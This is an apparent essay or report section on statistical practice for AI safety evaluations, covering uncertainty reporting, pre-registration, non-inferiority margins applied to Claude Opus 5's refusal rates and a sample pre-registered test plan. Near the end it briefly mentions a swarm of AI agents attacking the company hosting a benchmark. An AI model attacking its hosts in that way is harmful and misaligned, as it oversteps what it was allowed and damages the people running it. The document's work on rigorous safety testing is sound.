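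Another warning appears when two scores for the same model differ by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variance. On a test of 40 questions, three changed answers would trigger the warning. For scores near 100%, it would almost never appear, and Opus 4's 1.16-point drop in August 2025 would not trigger it. A threshold based on the standard error of the difference would avoid both problems, but many scores are published without the information needed to calculate that error.

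Kaur's reporting template for tests with no failures is the most detailed on uncertainty. Kaur asks for the exact number of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related prompts and an upper bound on the failure rate. The template uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues consider too wide. Erring on the wide side is easier to defend when setting an upper limit on the rate of a dangerous behaviour.

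The template also requires developers to define a trial, which determines what the interval measures. In its card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't tell how often an individual response, which is what a user receives, would be harmful.

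Developers already have nearly all of this information when they run a test. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials, and none that gave the correlation between related prompts. Developers can fill in the rest of the template after a test, but Kaur requires them to choose the smallest detectable difference before seeing the results.

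## Pre-registered comparisons between model versions

Kaur's rule that developers choose the smallest detectable difference before seeing the results is a small part of pre-registration. In full pre-registration, researchers write down their hypothesis, test and analysis in advance and file this plan with a registry, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which time-stamps it. They can keep the plan private until they publish. Readers can then check the results against the plan and see which decisions came later.

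Without a pre-registered plan, a developer comparing two models can choose the metric, baseline, prompts and threshold after seeing the scores, and each choice can change the conclusion. Whether Claude Opus 5 looks more honest than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience depends on the metric, and whether Claude Mythos Preview looks less safe than Opus 4.6 depends on the prompts. Google called a 5.32-point rise in unjustified refusals "slight" without giving a cutoff for that term.

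This can happen without bad faith, because people who have worked on a model for months tend to find good reasons for the measure that favours it. The choice of measure can make a large difference. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who predicts whether a social-media post will get at least 10 reposts and can report an accuracy close to 100%, because few posts get that many. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation.

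### From clinical trials to machine learning

Medical researchers set up the first trial registries in the 1960s, originally to help them recruit participants. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces modern preregistration to parapsychology, the study of claims such as telepathy. In 1974 Martin Johnson, an editor of a new parapsychology journal, introduced a policy that experimenters should set out their hypotheses and methods before starting a study. Psychologists and economists adopted the idea on a large scale only in the 2010s.

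Research on language processing was slower to adopt pre-registration. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. The paper lists questions for researchers to answer in advance about the hypotheses, the data, the outcome and how to measure it, the settings and the analysis. It also recommends stating the sample size, because a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks right will eventually get the result they want. It allows researchers to depart from the plan if they report the changes and the reasons. It considers work without a plan still legitimate, but says researchers should label it exploratory, meaning that it suggests hypotheses and doesn't confirm them.

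Hofman and colleagues split the plan into two forms. In the first, completed before training a model, researchers specify the question, the test data, the metrics with any thresholds, and the baselines. In the second, completed after training but before the final test, they report what has changed since the first form and whether they have already looked at the test data. That last disclosure is awkward for AI developers because they run safety tests on snapshots throughout training.

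Six PhD students tried the pre-registration forms on a practice problem, and five saw clear value in them. When asked what they would do if the final score disappointed them, three described going back to the test data, which would have biased the result if they hadn't reported it. They seemed to overlook the importance of using the test data only once, and Hofman and colleagues suggest that some researchers may need more training to understand the reasoning behind pre-registration. Six students are too few to show whether pre-registration improves results.

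### Proposals for AI evaluations

*PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, covers an evaluation from setting goals to reporting results, with pre-registration after the planning stage. They complain that recent system cards from the largest developers include very little about why the developers chose their tests or whether they ran others and left them out. If developers published their plans in advance, readers could check whether any planned tests were missing from the results. Reuel and colleagues also say an evaluation should have an analysis plan made in advance, but their platform leaves recording it to separate registries.

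Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, ask teams to set release floors before they see a system's scores, so that nobody can choose a floor to fit the result. These floors are minimum scores that the system must reach on every measure of quality, not just on average. They tested the idea on software that drafts statistical reports for lawyers challenging racial disparities in California sentencing, but admit that they set no floors in advance. The system's average score from the AI grader was 0.92. It would have failed a uniform floor of 0.80, because it scored 0.74 and 0.75 on two of its nine measures, but it would have passed a floor of 0.70. Without a plan, either floor would have been easy to defend. They didn't release that version.

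Others have already pre-registered tests of commercial models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026, after a pilot with 14 existing models. The protocol fixed the data, settings and exclusion rules, and specified which future models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would qualify. Six models later qualified. None of them was available when the protocol was registered, so nobody could have seen their results beforehand.

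*norregel* (2026), a pre-registered benchmark on figures in Norwegian law, includes several Claude models and is a good example of how to report an unclear result. One test looked for worse answers in Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian, and found no significant difference in 189 pairs of questions. The paper calls this inconclusive instead of claiming equal performance in both forms. It also gives an interval that rules out a disadvantage of more than 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but labels the interval exploratory and notes that it doesn't account for similarities between related questions.

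None of these papers describes a frontier developer pre-registering a safety comparison between two of its own models. This is only weak evidence that no developer has done so, since one could have published a plan on its website or in a system card that the papers don't discuss. Anthropic came close with Claude Opus 4.5 by comparing the model's research abilities with thresholds it had chosen in advance. But those thresholds concerned what the model could do, not whether it was safer than an older one.

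### Testing the claim that a model is "comparable"

A pre-registered plan also needs a test that suits the claim. A developer that says a new model "performs comparably" to an old one is claiming that any worsening is small, which an ordinary significance test can't establish.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a new drug is cheaper or has fewer side effects than the standard treatment. They need to show only that it isn't much less effective. In a non-inferiority trial, they choose the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, called the margin, and conclude that the new drug is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that the same kind of test for predictive models starts by assuming that the new model is unacceptably worse, and rejects that assumption only if the data provide enough evidence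 against it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which audits AI decision models, notes that regulators require drug companies to fix the margin before seeing the data.

A smaller test makes it harder to pass a non-inferiority rule, because its wider interval is less likely to lie entirely below the margin. If a developer may instead call two models comparable whenever it finds no significant fall, a smaller test makes that claim easier to make. In the earlier example of a fall from 95% to 93% on 200 prompts per model, the loss wasn't significant but could have been as large as 6.7 points, so the new model would fail a non-inferiority test with any margin smaller than that.

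Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, calculate how often a developer would release a worse model under two different rules. Suppose that the developer will accept a loss of 0.05 on some score, the true loss is 0.20, and the standard error of the difference is 0.10. If the developer releases the model unless a test detects excessive harm, it will release the model about 56% of the time. If it requires proof of non-inferiority, it will release the model less than 0.1% of the time.

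In simulations with 32 categories, a model that was slightly worse than the allowed limit in one category passed the "no detected harm" rule 99.7% of the time and the non-inferiority test 2.6% of the time. The 99.7% figure doesn't mean that the rule would miss a much larger regression. But the usual correction for multiple categories makes a regression harder to declare, which has the perverse effect that a model passes the rule more easily when it is tested on more categories.

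The margin should reflect how large a difference matters, but researchers don't always choose it that way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points, partly because its test couldn't have supported a smaller margin, and advises a smaller one where wrong actions have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), a comparison of compressed coding models, uses 3 points and usefully reports that its verdicts in one table would be the same for any margin between 2.6 and 3.1. A margin of 2 or 3 points would be very wide for a refusal test on which the old model fails less than 3% of the time.

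### Claude Opus 5 against three margins

Claude Opus 5's harmless response rate through the API is 96.34% (± 0.16%), compared with 97.46% (± 0.13%) for Claude Opus 4.8, a fall of 1.12 percentage points. If each ± is a 95% margin and the samples are independent, the 95% interval for the fall runs from 0.91 to 1.33 points. If each ± is a standard error, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.52 points.

| Largest fall that counts as "comparable" | If ± is a 95% margin (worst case 1.33) | If ± is a standard error (worst case 1.52) |
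|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Fails | Fails |
| 1.5 points | Passes | Fails |
| 2 points | Passes | Passes |

With a margin of 1.5 points, the verdict depends on what the ± means, which Anthropic doesn't define. A pass is more likely, because the child-safety results in the same card suggest that the ± is a 95% margin of error. But if the printed figures ignore the similarity between translations of the same request, the true interval could be wider. With seven languages and a correlation of 0.5 between translations, the standard errors would double, and the worst case would be 1.53 points, just over the margin, even if the ± is a 95% margin of error.

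A plan that fixes the margin but not the confidence level still leaves room to choose the verdict. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* compares its margin with the end of a 90% interval, a common choice for non-inferiority because only one end counts. By that rule, the worst case for Opus 5 is 1.29 or 1.46 points, depending on how one reads the ±, and the model passes at a margin of 1.5 either way.

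Anthropic could probably settle the question with data it already has. If both models answered the same prompts, a correlation of 0.12 between their scores would be enough to bring the worst case down to 1.5 points on the standard-error reading. Anthropic reports much higher correlations, from 0.3 to 0.7, on popular tests, most of which measure ability.

At a margin of 2 points, Opus 5 is both significantly worse than Opus 4.8 and non-inferior to it, because the decline is real but within the margin. That margin may be too wide for failure rates this low. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose from 2.54% to 3.66%, a 44% increase, and a 2-point margin would have allowed it to reach 4.54%, a 79% increase. Developers of models with low failure rates might do better to set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring that the new model fail at most 1.25 times as often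 as the old one. Opus 5 would miss that margin on either reading of the ±, because the intervals for the ratio, 1.35 to 1.54 and 1.26 to 1.64, both lie above 1.25.

Anyone who picks a margin for Opus 5 today already knows the fall was 1.12 points, so these verdicts only illustrate the method. A margin would be informative if Anthropic had published it before the test.

### A one-page plan for a refusal comparison

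The number of prompts a non-inferiority test needs depends on the gap between the margin and the true fall. If both models give harmless responses 97% of the time, a developer needs about 4,600 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of showing that any fall is under 1 point. If the new model's true rate is half a point lower, the developer needs about 19,700 per model, because only half a point separates the true fall from the margin.

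Searching for regressions in many categories requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that this correction is unnecessary when the model has to pass in every category. A model that is unacceptably worse in one category can pass only if the test for that category errs, and the chance of that error does not depend on the number of other categories.

Requiring a model to pass in every policy area makes good models fail more often. If a model has an 80% chance of passing in each of 16 independent areas, it has only about a 3% chance of passing in all of them. For two equally safe models and a margin of 3 points in each area, raising the overall chance to 80% takes about 1,120 prompts per area. The plan below uses that figure, and all its numbers are illustrative.

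| Item | What the developer commits to before the test |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,120 harmful requests in each of 16 policy areas, 17,920 in all, with each request in one language only. The team that trains the model never sees them. |
| Grader | One named model version with fixed instructions, which doesn't know which model wrote a response. People check 500 randomly chosen labels for each model, including responses that the grader passed. |
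| Runs | Each model answers every prompt once with extended reasoning and once without. The two results are averaged into one score per prompt. |
| Baseline | The released snapshot of the previous model, rerun in the same week with the same settings. |
| Primary measure | The rise in the share of harmful responses through the API, compared prompt by prompt. |
| Margin | 1 point overall and 3 points in each area. The upper end of the 95% interval for the rise must be lower. |
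| Over-refusals | A rise of less than 0.5 points on 5,000 acceptable requests about sensitive subjects, judged in the same way. |
| Categories | The model must pass overall, in every area and on over-refusals. |
| Failure | The old model stays the default. A repaired model takes a new test with new prompts. |
| Changes | A dated list of every departure from the plan. All other analyses carry the label "exploratory". |

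The over-refusal rule prevents a model from passing by refusing more. The requirement for new prompts after a failure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who simulated a developer that tested up to 100 unacceptable versions of a model on the same data and released any that passed. With 100 versions and no correction, the developer released a harmful one 97.5% of the time.

A margin of 3 points per area would allow the rate of harmful responses in an area to double from 3% to 6%. For subjects such as child abuse, a developer would probably want a margin of 1 point or less. Testing to that margin would take about 10,000 prompts in that area alone, which may be more distinct requests than the developer's experts can write.

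The failure rule is the part developers are least likely to accept. In a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the old model every time because their test was too small to certify any new one, including one that was better on average. They do not claim to have shown that their procedure benefits large language models. Readers would still gain a lot from a milder rule that let a developer release a model that fails, but required it to publish the interval and barred it from calling the model comparable.

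### Objections

Developers have good reason to keep safety prompts secret, since a published prompt can end up in a model's training data or help an attacker. They can still commit to their prompts by publishing a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. *PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the instructions given to medical AI systems, locks the prompts, random seeds and decision rules before the test and deposits hashes in a public archive. A developer could publish only the hash on the day it finished the plan, and later let a few outside reviewers confirm that the files match the hash.

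*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar compromise for conference papers. Authors would release their evidence publicly where that is safe and show it to confidential reviewers where it isn't. If even confidential review is impossible, they could describe the result but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The proposal doesn't cover system cards, but the same rule would suit them.

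A hash proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the developer hashed only one plan or did so before running the test. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing prevents a dishonest researcher from registering several plans, or one for a study that is already finished. Both kinds of cheating become much harder if an outside organisation holds the prompts and runs both models. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models before release, so this wouldn't require a new kind of institution, but developers would have to give outsiders access to both the old and new models in the busy weeks before a launch.

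Frequent test revisions are a limited obstacle to pre-registration, because a plan has to fix the test for only one comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI both already rerun some older models on their current tests. Søgaard and colleagues worry that researchers who share a public dataset will have seen it before they register a plan, which would limit each dataset to one properly planned study. Developers that write new prompts for each release mostly avoid this problem, but they should say how they chose the prompts, since that choice can favour the new model.

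Planned revisions don't help with faults discovered during the test, as when OpenAI found that its grader had wrongly marked translations of hateful text as violations. The plan can allow the developer to correct such faults if it applies the correction to both models and reports the scores before and after.

Margins also create a problem when models change often. If five releases in a row each pass a 1-point margin but are 0.8 points worse than the one before, the harmless response rate falls by 4 points in total. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every new model with a fixed older model and setting a margin for the total loss.

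The pressure of a release date is a harder problem. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience pre-registration adds little work, and a one-page plan should take a safety team a few days at most. The main difficulty arises when a model fails shortly before its launch, with customers waiting and a competitor about to release its own. A developer might respond by setting margins so wide that no model ever fails. But it would have to publish those margins, and outsiders could challenge a margin of 5 points much more easily than the word "comparable".

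Finally, a plan can't include tests for failures that nobody has imagined. Few people would have written a test in 2025 for a swarm of agents attacking the company that hosts a benchmark, and OpenAI built its honeypot test only after such an attack. Søgaard and colleagues describe a related fear that a badge for planned research would draw people away from open-ended exploration. Losing that exploration would be serious in safety testing, because much of what developers know about their models' failures comes from experts probing without a fixed script.

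System cards should therefore report exploratory results beside the planned comparison and label them as exploratory. The label shouldn't stop a developer from acting on them. One clear case of a model helping to plan an attack is reason enough to delay a release, whether or not anyone had planned to look for it. Unplanned favourable results deserve more caution, because a developer that looks at enough numbers is likely to find some that improved by chance.
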